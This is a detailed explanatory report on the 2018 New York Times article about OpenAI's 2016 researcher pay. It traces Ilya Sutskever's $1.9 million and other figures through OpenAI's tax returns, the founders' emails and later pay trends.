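# The 2018 New York Times report on OpenAI researchers' pay

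## What the article reported in April 2018

In April 2018, Cade Metz of The New York Times reported what OpenAI had paid some of its leading researchers. OpenAI, then a nonprofit artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, had paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in 2016. Metz took the figure from a tax return that OpenAI, as a charity, had to make public.

The New York Times published the article online on 19 April under the headline "A.I. Researchers Are Making More Than $1 Million, Even at a Nonprofit", and in print the next day, starting on page B1, as *Soaring Salaries In A.I. Research* (2018). Some copies of the online headline mistakenly have "$10 Million". OpenAI's entire spending for the year was about $11 million.

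IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018), a Bloomberg story from that February, had already mentioned in passing that top researchers earned seven figures. Metz added names and sums from an official document.

### Why OpenAI's pay was public

When OpenAI announced its existence on 11 December 2015, it said its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla. Donors committed a total of $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. The donors were Altman, Musk, OpenAI's chief technology officer Greg Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston and Peter Thiel, Amazon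 Web Services, Infosys and YC Research.

In 2016 OpenAI asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, to recognise it as a 501(c)(3) charity. US law exempts these organisations from income tax because they serve charitable, scientific or similar purposes, and forbids them to distribute profits to insiders. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI described its goal to the IRS in nearly the same words it had used in public.

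Tax exemption comes with disclosure obligations. Most US tax-exempt organisations file a yearly return, Form 990, with the IRS and must make it public. A charity uses the form to name its directors, officers and best-paid staff and to report what each received. Charities must keep each return open to inspection for three years, including schedules and attachments, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*. Most may withhold their donors' names. An outsider could therefore find out what Sutskever earned in 2016, but not how much each backer had given towards it.

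OpenAI hired from the same small group of people as Google, but only OpenAI had to publish figures on their pay. Google's parent company, Alphabet, must publish the pay of a few top executives because it sells shares to the public, but a research scientist there can earn millions without appearing in any public document.

### The figures

Sutskever received the largest sum. As a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, he helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that led much of the field to take up deep learning, the method behind most AI since. He came to OpenAI from Google.

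Ian Goodfellow, also from Google, received more than $800,000, though he joined only in March 2016. He was known for inventing generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, so that both improve. The third researcher, Pieter Abbeel, joined in June and received $425,000. He is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on machines that learn physical skills.

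These numbers match the return. *Openai Inc*, a page in the database of charity filings run by the news organisation ProPublica, lists $1,900,000 for Sutskever, $808,243 for Goodfellow and $425,000 for Abbeel in 2016. The article's "more than" for Sutskever's pay is literally true only if it includes the $12,282 that OpenAI reported separately as other compensation.

Metz also reported that OpenAI spent about $11 million in its first year, more than $7 million of it on staff, and that it had 52 employees. The spending figures match the $11,237,676 in total expenses and $7,056,443 in staff costs listed on Siviq, a website that reproduces data from nonprofit returns. The 52 employees include everyone who worked for OpenAI at any point in the year, because that is how Form 990 counts them, so dividing the staff costs by 52 does not give a typical salary. Pay was also very uneven. Sutskever,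 Goodfellow and Abbeel accounted for about 45% of staff costs, including their benefits.

Some of what Metz reported about the three must have come from reporting beyond the return. OpenAI did not list their hiring dates or previous employers on it, and reported their bonuses without calling them signing bonuses. These details affect how the sums should be read. Goodfellow's covers about ten months and Abbeel's about seven, but scaling either up to a full year would be misleading because a signing bonus is paid only once.

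The headline refers to "researchers" making more than $1 million, but the tax return shows only one person at OpenAI above that amount, Sutskever, whose total included a bonus as well as salary. The plural may be fair for the industry as a whole, where Metz reported that top names could earn millions, but the filing is not evidence for that.

### Why a nonprofit paid so much

Metz wrote that pay was high mainly because few people understood the technology and a great many companies wanted to hire them. He cited an estimate from Element AI, a Montreal company that sold AI services to other businesses, that 22,000 people worldwide had the skills for AI research.

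That number is a rough estimate. According to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*, the unrounded count was 22,064 researchers with doctorates, of whom 3,074 were looking for work. Element AI counted people with a PhD whose LinkedIn profiles mentioned subjects such as deep learning and tools such as Python or TensorFlow. Few researchers in China or Japan would turn up in such a search, a bias Element AI acknowledged.

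The press accounts disagree on one of Element AI's filters. BetaKit reported that Element AI counted people who finished their doctorates in 2015 or earlier, while IndustryWeek reported that it counted those who finished since 2015. The difference matters because, according to IndustryWeek, the total rose to as many as 90,000 when Element AI dropped the date restriction.

Other estimates differed even more. A few months earlier, the Chinese internet company Tencent had counted 200,000 to 300,000 people, including industry practitioners as well as researchers. Element AI's previous figure had been "fewer than 10,000", but that came from a search of people active at academic conferences, so the increase to 22,000 reflects a change of method and doesn't measure how fast the pool was growing. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, attributes such gaps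 to the lack of an accepted definition of an "AI expert".

Element AI also stood to gain from a low number because, as IndustryWeek pointed out, its services look more attractive to a company that believes it cannot hire its own team. Element AI's chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, answered that the shortage was real and was holding back his own company's growth, and that the count was meant to get governments and universities to train more people.

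AI specialists may still have been scarce, but a pool of 22,000 or 90,000 can at most explain why their pay was high in general, not why one of them was paid $1.9 million.

The article also included an argument from Chris Nicholson, who ran the AI startup Skymind, that a famous researcher attracts other recruits. A laboratory that hires one has a better chance of hiring people who want to work with that person, so it can be rational to pay for both the researcher and the recruiting advantage. This fits OpenAI in early 2016, when it was new and had no products or track record. But the argument is one executive's opinion about how the market worked, and a list of payments cannot confirm it.

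Metz also reported that specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year. This is the hardest figure in the article to check, because Metz did not name his sources for it. According to OpenAI's return, John Schulman, a founding member and senior researcher, received $275,000 in 2016, and Brockman, the chief technology officer, received $175,000. Both sums are below that range. If the range is roughly right, OpenAI paid a few people extremely well and some of its other senior staff rather modestly for the field.

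### Caveats and Sutskever's reply

Metz noted that the OpenAI figures included signing bonuses and that OpenAI gave no stock options. Because of the bonuses, the figures overstate what the three researchers could expect in an ordinary year. As a charity, OpenAI had no shares to give, and it answered "no" to the question about equity-based pay on its tax return. Stock made up a large part of a senior researcher's package at Google or Facebook, so comparing cash alone makes OpenAI look more generous than it was.

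Sutskever made a similar point in reply. He told Metz that he had turned down offers worth "multiple times the dollar amount I accepted at OpenAI", and that colleagues had done the same. If so, the $1.9 million was a discount, which he accepted for the sake of OpenAI's mission. In the article this is his word alone. He did not name the companies or the sums, and he had an obvious interest in the point. (Other evidence on the rival offers has come out since.)

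### Departures

Despite high pay, some researchers had left OpenAI by the time the article appeared. Goodfellow had returned to Google after about a year. Abbeel had left to start a robotics company, but OpenAI (2018) listed him in a notice of 20 February 2018 as a new adviser who had completed his sabbatical there. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member, had left to lead AI work at Tesla.

In the same notice, OpenAI announced that Musk would leave its board because his company, Tesla, was becoming more focused on AI and his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict". He would continue to donate and advise. Metz mentioned the departure but did not connect it with the pay figures.

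### A story about the labour market

Metz wrote about what AI expertise cost and who could afford it. The word "even" in the headline expresses some surprise at how far the market had pushed up pay, since a charity without shares was also paying seven figures. Metz did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the rules for charities or argue that $1.9 million was too much for a nonprofit to pay. Other people later used the numbers to question OpenAI's nonprofit character, an argument the article had not made.

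Other outlets took it the same way at the time. In *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million*, MIT Technology Review concluded that employers should set aside most of their budget for wages. Brown's *Elon Musk-Linked OpenAI is Paying Researchers Huge Money to Save Humanity*, in the online magazine Inverse, treated the pay as a sign of how seriously OpenAI took its mission.

Brown's piece also shows how quickly the details became inaccurate. It says OpenAI paid "some researchers" more than $1 million, but the tax return supports that for only one. It also says Wojciech Zaremba, another founding member, called OpenAI's offer to him "borderline crazy", but he had used those words for the offers he turned down to join OpenAI.

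### How the return surfaced

Brown described the filing as "discovered on Thursday", referring to 19 April, the day Metz's article went online. The return itself had been signed in December 2017, almost a year after the end of the period it covers.

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk among other things, had asked OpenAI for its Form 990 several times without getting one. The commenter wanted to correct the belief that OpenAI had $1 billion. They thought it had only a pledge, and that its Form 990 would show how much money it had received. Someone else in the discussion searched the IRS's public data for OpenAI's name and found only an unrelated organisation with "openair" in its title.

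The disclosure rules can explain this without any evasion by OpenAI. Under the IRS's *Exempt organization public disclosure and availability requirements*, a charity must let people inspect and copy the returns it has filed. OpenAI had no 2016 return to provide until it filed one.

A later commenter in the same discussion wrote that the return had "just surfaced" on GuideStar, a website that collects charity filings. The commenter skipped the salaries and addressed the original question, writing that OpenAI had taken in about $13 million in 2016 and ended the year with assets of about $2.6 million.

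## What OpenAI's tax filings show about pay

The 2016 return gives more detail about pay than Metz's article did, including a split of each person's total into salary, bonus and benefits. OpenAI's returns for every year from 2017 to 2024 list no one above $1 million, so Sutskever's $1.9 million was a one-off, at least in the kind of pay that Form 990 covers.

### How a salary gets into Form 990

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 includes the IRS's rules on whom a charity must list, which have hardly changed since 2016. A charity must list all its current directors and officers, even those it pays nothing. It must also list its "key employees", who are well-paid staff with a large share of responsibility for the organisation, and the five best-paid employees outside those groups, provided each received more than $100,000. It must list some former officers and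 staff too, if they received enough. The form does not name other employees.

The charity reports three amounts for each listed person. The most important is reportable compensation, which it copies from the wage statement that US employers send to their employees and the tax authorities each year. This is taxable pay, so it includes all of a signing bonus in the year the employee receives it but excludes shares that have not yet produced taxable income. The second amount is taxable pay from related organisations, which are entities tied to the charity by control or ownership. The third is an estimate of other compensation, such as untaxed benefits.

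Schedule J gives more detail on anyone whose combined total exceeds $150,000. It divides taxable pay into base pay, bonus and other pay, and also lists deferred pay and untaxed benefits. The taxable parts must add up to the amounts in the main list, so an outsider can check one against the other.

The first column alone can greatly understate someone's pay because it leaves out money from related organisations. Chris Clark, OpenAI's chief operating officer, received $40,942 from OpenAI in 2016 and another $164,871 from a related organisation.

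### Salaries and bonuses in 2016

OpenAI listed eleven people in its 2016 return and paid eight of them. These are the amounts that came from OpenAI itself:

| Name | Base pay | Bonus | Benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | $900,000 | $1,000,000 | $12,282 | $1,912,282 |
| Ian Goodfellow | $208,243 | $600,000 | $11,619 | $819,862 |
| Pieter Abbeel | $175,000 | $250,000 | $4,360 | $429,360 |
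| Vicki Cheung | $297,917 | – | $5,851 | $303,768 |
| John Schulman | $275,000 | – | $5,596 | $280,596 |
| Diederik Kingma | $172,917 | – | $9,516 | $182,433 |
| Greg Brockman | $175,000 | – | $5,801 | $180,801 |
| Chris Clark | $40,942 | – | – | $40,942 |

The "Other" column in Siviq's summary table of these figures is unreliable. Only three of the eight people received a bonus, but the table attaches the three amounts to the first three names in the Schedule J data, so the $1 million bonus appears next to Kingma, a researcher who received none. Adding each bonus to base pay and comparing the total with taxable pay in the main list shows who received it. Sutskever's base pay plus $1,000,000 equals his taxable pay of $1,900,000, Goodfellow's plus $600,000 equals $808,243, and Abbeel's plus $250,000 equals $425,000.

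The bonuses made up 52% of Sutskever's total, 73% of Goodfellow's and 58% of Abbeel's, so none of the totals is a yearly salary.

Scaled up to a full year, Goodfellow's base pay was very roughly $250,000 and Abbeel's $300,000. Schulman's and Cheung's was in the same range. Four of the six researchers and research engineers on the list therefore had fairly similar salaries, and the large differences between them came from signing bonuses. Sutskever's base pay was about three times as high as theirs.

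Brockman earned less than a fifth of Sutskever's base pay. Musk and Altman received nothing. OpenAI reported that Musk worked for it three hours a week and Altman five.

Bonuses for Sutskever, Goodfellow and Abbeel made up 26% of OpenAI's staff costs. With bonuses included, the three accounted for 45% of those costs. Without the bonuses, their share would have been about a quarter of the smaller total, which is still large for three people out of 52.

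OpenAI reported that 16 people received more than $100,000, but its list names only seven of them. Under the rules, the list includes the five best-paid ordinary employees, so nobody left off it should have received more than the lowest-paid of those five, Kingma, who received $172,917. Wojciech Zaremba and Andrej Karpathy, both founding members, are not on the 2016 list, so even some founding researchers apparently earned less than a tenth of what Sutskever did. The 44 unnamed employees cost about $2.9 million in total, including all of OpenAI's payroll taxes, or about $66,000 each, though many had presumably worked for only part of the year.

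Siviq calculated that OpenAI's top pay in 2016 was higher than at 99% of similar nonprofits, but most of those nonprofits do not compete with Google for staff.

### Altman's loan

The return also contains a clue to where OpenAI got the money to pay its staff in 2016. Despite having $1 billion in pledges, OpenAI borrowed $3,750,000 from Altman, its co-chair, and reported the loan on the schedule for dealings with insiders as being for "operations". The board had approved the loan, which equalled more than half of that year's staff costs.

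OpenAI no longer owed the money at the end of the year. It reported a non-cash contribution of $3,784,637, which it valued as a "loan balance". This equals the $3,750,000 plus the $34,637 in interest that OpenAI recorded for 2016. Most likely, Altman gave up his claim to the money and OpenAI counted this as a donation.

The filing does not prove that Altman forgave the loan, because the public copy has the word "RESTRICTED" in place of the donor's name. Someone else could have taken over the loan from Altman and then forgiven it. The return also suggests that whoever forgave the loan gave OpenAI nothing else directly that year. To show that it has broad public support, a charity must calculate how much each large donor, other than governments and other public charities, gave beyond 2% of the charity's total support. OpenAI reported $3,508,943, exactly the amount that a single donor giving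 $3,784,637 would produce. The remaining contributions came to exactly $10 million, and the return does not identify those donors either.

At the end of 2017, OpenAI also owed $3,006,575 on a loan from one or more of its officers or directors, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which reproduces the 2018 return. The debt was gone a year later, and the return doesn't include the lender's name.

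### Sutskever's pay falls

The table below shows three founding members' pay across OpenAI's tax returns. The pay figures come from ProPublica and include only taxable pay. Staff costs are for the charity alone.

| Year | Sutskever, from the charity | Sutskever, from related organisations | Schulman, both sources | Brockman, both sources | Charity's staff costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,900,000 | $0 | $275,000 | $175,000 | $7,056,443 |
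| 2017 | $748,908 | $0 | $718,728 | $264,201 | $15,775,142 |
| 2018 | $175,000 | $0 | $541,667 | $175,000 | $15,406,921 |
| 2019 | $29,167 | $234,274 | $466,932 | $41,692 | $615,645 |
| 2020 | $0 | $298,372 | not listed | $55,108 | $881,719 |
| 2021 | $0 | $278,609 | not listed | $57,442 | $327,614 |
| 2022 | $0 | $312,849 | not listed | $95,659 | $129,205 |
| 2023 | $0 | $300,000 | not listed | $65,000 | $0 |
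| 2024 | $0 | $108,149 | not listed | $240,176 | $14,076 |

In the 2018 article, Sutskever said he expected salaries at OpenAI to rise. His own pay had already fallen by more than half in 2017, to $748,908, and in 2018 it fell to $175,000, the same as Brockman's and less than a tenth of what he had received in 2016. If his $1 million signing bonus from 2016 was not repeated, that would explain most of the 2017 drop. It would not explain why his 2017 pay was also below his 2016 base pay, or why his pay fell again in 2018. Form 990 required OpenAI to report the amounts but not the reasons for them.

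Sutskever's prediction looks more accurate for his colleagues, at least at first. OpenAI paid its top earner less in 2017 than in 2016, but it paid the next few researchers much more. Schulman's pay rose to $718,728, almost as much as Sutskever's. Abbeel received $658,077, Kingma $545,833, Zaremba $508,584 and Karpathy $424,231. Six people received more than $400,000 in 2017, up from three in 2016.

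The top sums were lower again in 2018. Schulman received the most, $541,667, followed by Jakub Pachocki with $416,667, Szymon Sidor with $413,334, Kingma with $385,128 and Dario Amodei with $384,167. Amodei and Sutskever both held the title of research director, but Amodei received more than twice as much as Sutskever.

OpenAI was still making extra payments on top of salary in 2018. Schulman's base pay that year was $266,667, so about half of his taxable pay came from bonuses or other payments, compared with a third for Pachocki. Schulman had been at OpenAI since the beginning, so the extra pay was probably not a signing bonus. Base pay was therefore not necessarily all that a researcher could expect after the first year.

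### From 2019, most of the pay is elsewhere

In 2019 OpenAI created a capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, which could give investors and staff a limited return. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 described the company as a way to "rapidly scale investments in compute and talent". Most staff went onto the company's payroll, and the charity's own headcount fell from 113 in 2018 to 11 in 2020.

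Sutskever and Brockman probably changed employers around the start of March 2019. The charity paid each of them $29,167 that year, which is exactly two months of Sutskever's $175,000 salary. From 2020 on, the charity paid Sutskever nothing, and his taxable pay appears only in the column for related organisations.

He stayed on the list because he was a director, but most researchers dropped off it. A charity has to list the five best-paid of its own ordinary employees, not its subsidiary's, so a researcher who worked only for OpenAI LP would not appear, however much the company paid. Schulman last appears in 2019. The five employees in the 2020 return were four members of the technical staff and one of the policy staff, with taxable pay of between $157,607 and $292,954 from the charity and the company combined. They were the best paid of 11 people, so their pay is a poor guide to the top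 of OpenAI's scale. The largest payment from the charity itself in 2020, $200,000, went to a board member, Shivon Zilis.

This information could disappear without OpenAI breaking any rules. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told ABC News that OpenAI had to report changes to its structure on its annual returns, and it did. Those returns are a poor record of pay when a small charity controls a large company.

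The charity's total staff costs also stop being a useful guide to pay. In 2019 they came to $615,645, less than the $1,152,325 that the nine listed people whom the charity paid had received from it. OpenAI reported a negative amount for ordinary wages, minus $1,264,221, probably because it subtracted what the company paid back for staff they shared. In 2020 it reported a repayment of this kind, $691,685.

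OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 shows that the charity's staff costs had fallen to $129,205. The charity had one employee in 2024.

### What the form leaves out

Equity is the most serious gap. On Schedule J, a charity must state whether any listed person took part in an equity-based pay arrangement with the charity or a related organisation. OpenAI answered "no" for 2016 and 2020, and "yes" for 2023.

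In a short explanation on its 2024 return, OpenAI reported that three of the listed people held "profits interests" in a related organisation, but it did not name the three people. A profits interest is a right to share in a company's future gains. If the company sold everything and closed on the day it granted the interest, the holder would get nothing, so OpenAI could report a value of $0 at grant. The interest may later become very valuable, but the form has no line for its later value. Readers therefore cannot use these returns to value the founders' later stakes in the company.

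Form 990 was a good source on 2016 pay for the people it covered, because cash and benefits were close to a researcher's whole package. Once equity became part of the pay, the form could show a modest salary for someone with a very valuable stake.

The 2016 return contains no employment contracts or rival offers, so it cannot show whether Sutskever gave up more money elsewhere. OpenAI had no audited accounts that year, and the return has at least one obvious error, listing Schulman as working zero hours a week. Some later entries are also doubtful. In the 2018 return, OpenAI reported that nine people received more than $100,000, exactly the number of paid people it listed. But the other 104 employees shared about $10 million in wages, an average of about $97,000, so it is hard to believe that none of them received more than $100,000.

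The returns are slow, too. OpenAI signed the one for 2024 in November 2025, almost eleven months after the year had ended.

That return lists pay for twelve people, all of them current or former directors or officers. Brockman had the highest taxable pay, $240,176, about an eighth of what Sutskever received in 2016. Altman, the chief executive, received $65,638. Sutskever, listed as a former director, is the only researcher from the 2016 list who appears.

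## How OpenAI set its researchers' pay

Some of the reasons for the 2016 amounts are in the founders' emails, which started to come out in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and OpenAI's public replies to it. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of them. In November 2015 the founders planned to pay a modest, flat salary. Three months later they agreed to pay more, mostly because they feared DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory.

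Musk, Altman and Brockman wrote these emails while they were making the decisions, so the emails are better evidence than anyone's later memory. But the two sides in a lawsuit chose most of what the public can read, and the founders also discussed the project by phone.

### A salary plus another company's stock

In May 2015, when Altman first suggested the nonprofit to Musk, he wrote that its technology could belong to the world while the staff got "startup-like compensation if it works". By June he planned for the laboratory to pay a competitive salary and for Y Combinator (YC), which he ran, to add equity. Researchers could then get rich from something "uncorrelated to what they build", which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

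Musk was less sure by 20 November, when he told Altman in an email that YC stock on top of a nonprofit salary "muddies the alignment of incentives" (OpenAI, 2024). He thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

He also made his own proposal that month, which became an exhibit at the trial. According to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, he suggested a cash salary and bonuses that staff could convert into YC stock, if Altman agreed, or into stock in his rocket company, SpaceX. "I can pretty much do what I want on the SpaceX side," he wrote, since SpaceX was private.

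Brockman was already sending out offers. On 22 November he showed Musk the offer template, which had a salary of $175,000. A separate letter promised each researcher 0.25% of every YC "batch", the group of startups YC funds together, for as long as the researcher was there. Formally this was pay for advising YC. Musk accepted the template but wanted the default to be a cash bonus that staff would earn over time by staying, though they could choose stock instead.

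The founders knew that $175,000 was low. In an email on 8 December, Musk drafted an opening for the launch announcement that admitted "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", and Altman kept the line in his own version. Musk also wrote in the email that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent.

### The December raise

At 11:30 a.m. on 11 December, two hours before the launch, Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind was about to give everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill the new organization. He had heard that DeepMind's people were cornering researchers at NIPS, the field's main conference. He asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, as a sign that OpenAI would take care of them.

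Musk replied by asking whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", without mentioning the money. Altman answered at 12:15 that Sutskever had just given his word. The released exchange contains neither an objection to the raise nor explicit approval of it, but OpenAI went ahead. Brockman later wrote that, the day after the launch, OpenAI had raised each founding salary by $100,000, the bottom of Altman's range, and asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

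A founding researcher's salary rose 57%, from $175,000 to $275,000, before OpenAI had published any research. Altman was responding to offers he expected DeepMind to make the next day, but the emails don't show how many it made.

### Brockman's pay scale

By February 2016 OpenAI was making its first full-time offers since the launch, and Brockman did not feel comfortable deciding on them alone. On the 21st he sent Musk and Altman the scale he was using:

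- **Founding team:** a $275,000 salary and 25 basis points (0.25%) of YC stock. They could switch permanently to a $125,000 yearly bonus, or the equivalent in YC or SpaceX stock.
- **New hires:** a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 yearly bonus, or the equivalent in the same stocks. Depending on a performance review, the bonus could be zero or well above the standard amount.
- **Special cases:** Brockman himself, Sutskever and "Trevor", presumably Trevor Blackwell, who was on the founding team's email list.

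Brockman wanted to keep salaries mostly flat and reward strong performers through the bonus. To compare the stock with cash, he assumed that nobody could sell it for eight years and discounted it by 20% for each year. That left about 17% of its value, so he counted stock that might eventually be worth $750,000 as $125,000. He admitted that the larger number sounded more impressive and was hard to estimate.

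He also equated the $125,000 bonus with 12 basis points of YC stock. If he meant both figures to be yearly, the founding team's 25 basis points were worth about $260,000 at that rate, and anyone who switched to the bonus would have given up about half of that, though he did not know whether anyone had switched.

The 2016 tax return suggests that OpenAI used this scale. John Schulman's base pay was exactly $275,000. Vicki Cheung's $297,917 equals 13 months' pay at the same rate, perhaps because her pay for December 2015 arrived in the new year. Not all the special cases were paid above this rate. Brockman received only the original offer of $175,000, while Sutskever's base pay was $900,000. Brockman's email gives no terms for either of them.

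The absence of the founding researchers Zaremba and Karpathy from the return is harder to explain. At $275,000 a year, they would have earned enough to be listed after about eight months. They may have worked less than that in 2016, or another organisation may have paid part of their salaries. The first offer letters came from YC Research, YC's nonprofit research arm, not from OpenAI.

### What rivals were paying

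Brockman's email also included some "salary datapoints" from competitors. Next to them are the amounts of taxable pay that OpenAI later reported for 2016:

| Person | Pay or offer elsewhere, according to Brockman | Taxable pay from OpenAI, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 a year in total, offered by DeepMind | $275,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million a year, offered by Facebook's AI laboratory | Not listed |
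| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 a year at Facebook, much of it in stock | Not listed |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year at Google | $808,243 |

These numbers are second-hand. Brockman probably got them from the candidates, who had a reason to give high figures. Facebook's offer to Zaremba was only verbal, and Schulman thought he could easily have got DeepMind to go up to $300,000.

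Even so, they show how much the sacrifice varied. Schulman gave up little or nothing in cash by choosing OpenAI. If Facebook's offer was serious, Zaremba turned down several times the founding salary. Metz had written about that choice in WIRED's 2016 article *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free*. In it, Zaremba described offers of two or three times his market value that OpenAI did not match. If Facebook's offer was one of them, his market value was between $400,000 and $625,000.

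Brockman wrote that Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" but worried about taking a pay cut from $800,000 to a standard package of $300,000. Brockman asked whether to hold firm and tell Tulloch to come only if he was excited enough to accept the lower pay. He also reported that Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash, and that OpenAI might have lost an intern because it paid $9,000 a month when Google's package was worth about $11,000. He wondered whether the flat scale made sense at all, and suggested a signing bonus as one way to recruit people.

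Musk answered just after midnight. "Let's go higher," he wrote, because otherwise OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". He was also willing to revisit existing staff's pay if necessary. Twelve minutes later, Brockman replied that he would work out the specifics with Altman.

Business Insider's *Sam Altman once told Elon Musk he worried Google Deepmind was trying* (2024) quotes Musk's line about DeepMind right after Altman's December request, so it reads as a reply to the $100,000 to $200,000 raise. Musk wrote it ten weeks later, in February, about Brockman's pay scale. The timing matters for explaining the 2016 figures, because the December raise produced salaries of $275,000, while the large signing bonuses fit the February exchange much better.

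### How Goodfellow's offer grew

Goodfellow is the only researcher whose pay can be traced from his old job to the tax return. Brockman thought Goodfellow was the best person at Google Brain, Google's other main AI group, and expected Google to fight to keep him. Google was paying him $765,000 a year, 78% of it in stock.

OpenAI planned to give Goodfellow the founding team's terms even though he was joining after the launch. That meant $275,000 in cash, or $400,000 with the standard bonus in place of YC stock, about half of his Google package. Goodfellow had said that money was not his main concern but that he wanted to be able to buy a house in the Bay Area. Brockman asked whether the offer should be final or should change in response to any counteroffer from Google.

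OpenAI paid him $208,243 in salary and a $600,000 bonus in 2016. The salary is about nine months' pay at $275,000 a year, which fits a start in late March, so OpenAI seems to have kept the planned salary and put the extra money into the bonus. The bonus equals what Brockman said Google was giving him in stock each year, so it looks as if OpenAI replaced one year of Google stock with cash.

That is only an inference from two matching round numbers. The email thread ends two days before Goodfellow's interview, with Brockman and Altman left to settle the details. It does not show what Google offered to keep him, who proposed $600,000, or whether Musk saw the final sum.

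It is also unclear whether Goodfellow took a pay cut. His $275,000 salary and the bonus would have come to $875,000 over a full first year, somewhat more than he had been making at Google. Without another large bonus, he would have made much less in his second year than Google had paid him, but he returned to Google after only 11 months, according to Metz (2018) in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*, the Independent's reprint of the article.

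### Sutskever and the $6 million offer

Sutskever's pay is the most famous figure in the article, but the emails explain it least. They contain no offer letter for him and no discussion of his $900,000 salary or $1 million bonus. The only hint is Brockman's worry that Google might offer Goodfellow "the numbers they threw at Ilya".

Sutskever told Metz in 2018 that he had turned down offers of multiples of his OpenAI pay, but he did not give a figure. On 11 May 2026, he testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had declined $6 million a year from Google, according to Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

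The two statements are consistent. Google's offer of $6 million a year was 3.2 times the $1.9 million he received in 2016 and 6.7 times his $900,000 base pay. The first ratio understates the gap, because more than half of the 2016 total was a signing bonus, while Google's offer was for every year. OpenAI paid him about $2.65 million over 2016 and 2017. Google would have paid him $12 million, or 4.5 times as much, if it had kept to its offer.

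It is less clear what the $6 million consisted of. Wang calls it a salary, while WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* calls it "annual compensation". WIRED's wording is more plausible because Google paid Goodfellow mostly in stock. If the offer Sutskever refused also included stock, its value would have depended partly on Google's share price.

Both statements also come from Sutskever himself, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Brockman and Musk provide some outside support for a large offer. Brockman made his remark in February 2016, when nobody was preparing for a trial, and Musk testified that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, repeatedly tried to get Sutskever to stay, as Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reported. Neither Brockman nor Musk gave an amount. Google very likely offered Sutskever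 far more than OpenAI paid him, but the exact figure depends on his sworn testimony a decade later.

### Stock, but not in OpenAI

These emails are consistent with Metz's report that OpenAI gave no stock options. Such options would have been rights to buy shares in OpenAI, whereas the founders discussed stock in other companies, either SpaceX or the startups in YC's portfolio. That stock would have gained value if those companies did well, whether or not OpenAI's research succeeded.

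OpenAI answered "no" to equity-based pay on its 2016 return, which fits this because it rules out equity from OpenAI itself. A researcher could still have received YC stock for advising YC, if YC did not count as a related organisation. The emails show that OpenAI offered such stock, but not who received any or what it was worth.

Later accounts have confused the terms of Sutskever's pay. A passage published by Big Think says OpenAI lured him with "$1.9 million a year plus stock". The $1.9 million was not a yearly rate, and OpenAI had no stock of its own to offer.

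### Researchers' pay in 2025 and 2026

The 2016 sums are small compared with recent offers. One person whom Meta, Facebook's parent company, tried to hire away from OpenAI told Woo, of The Information, that colleagues were shrugging off $25 million offers, when ten years earlier people had been impressed by $400,000. A founding researcher at OpenAI would have made that much in 2016 with the standard cash bonus. Reuters' *AI Giants Throw Millions at Rare 10,000x AI Talent* reported that OpenAI offered a few top researchers $2 million to stay, plus $20 million or more in additional equity, and that some had to stay only a year to collect the whole bonus. The cash alone is slightly more than Sutskever's total pay in 2016. Fortune (2026) described Meta's largest packages as reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars and even billions. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*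 (2026) reported that Google paid more than $2 billion to bring in the researcher Noam Shazeer and part of his startup's team, and that he left for OpenAI in June 2026.

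## The pay figures in disputes over OpenAI's nonprofit character

People who accuse OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit purpose have rarely mentioned what it paid its researchers in 2016. They mostly object to who controls its for-profit company and who gets rich from it. Musk, the most prominent of them, had wanted OpenAI to pay its researchers more.

### Who has cited the article

The clearest later citation of Metz's article is in *Inside Elon Musk's messy breakup with OpenAI*, a November 2024 Verge story about the founders' emails. It repeats the $1.9 million figure and Sutskever's remark about turning down larger offers. It also describes the founders' decision to put top talent first as an early compromise that led towards what Musk later called the pursuit of profit over principle. The story comes close to treating the pay as a flaw in OpenAI's nonprofit character, but it does not claim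 that the pay broke any rule.

At least one encyclopedia entry on OpenAI also cites Metz's article for the $7 million that OpenAI spent on its first 52 employees. Other citations are hard to find, and there is no sign that either side in Musk's lawsuit used the article as evidence.

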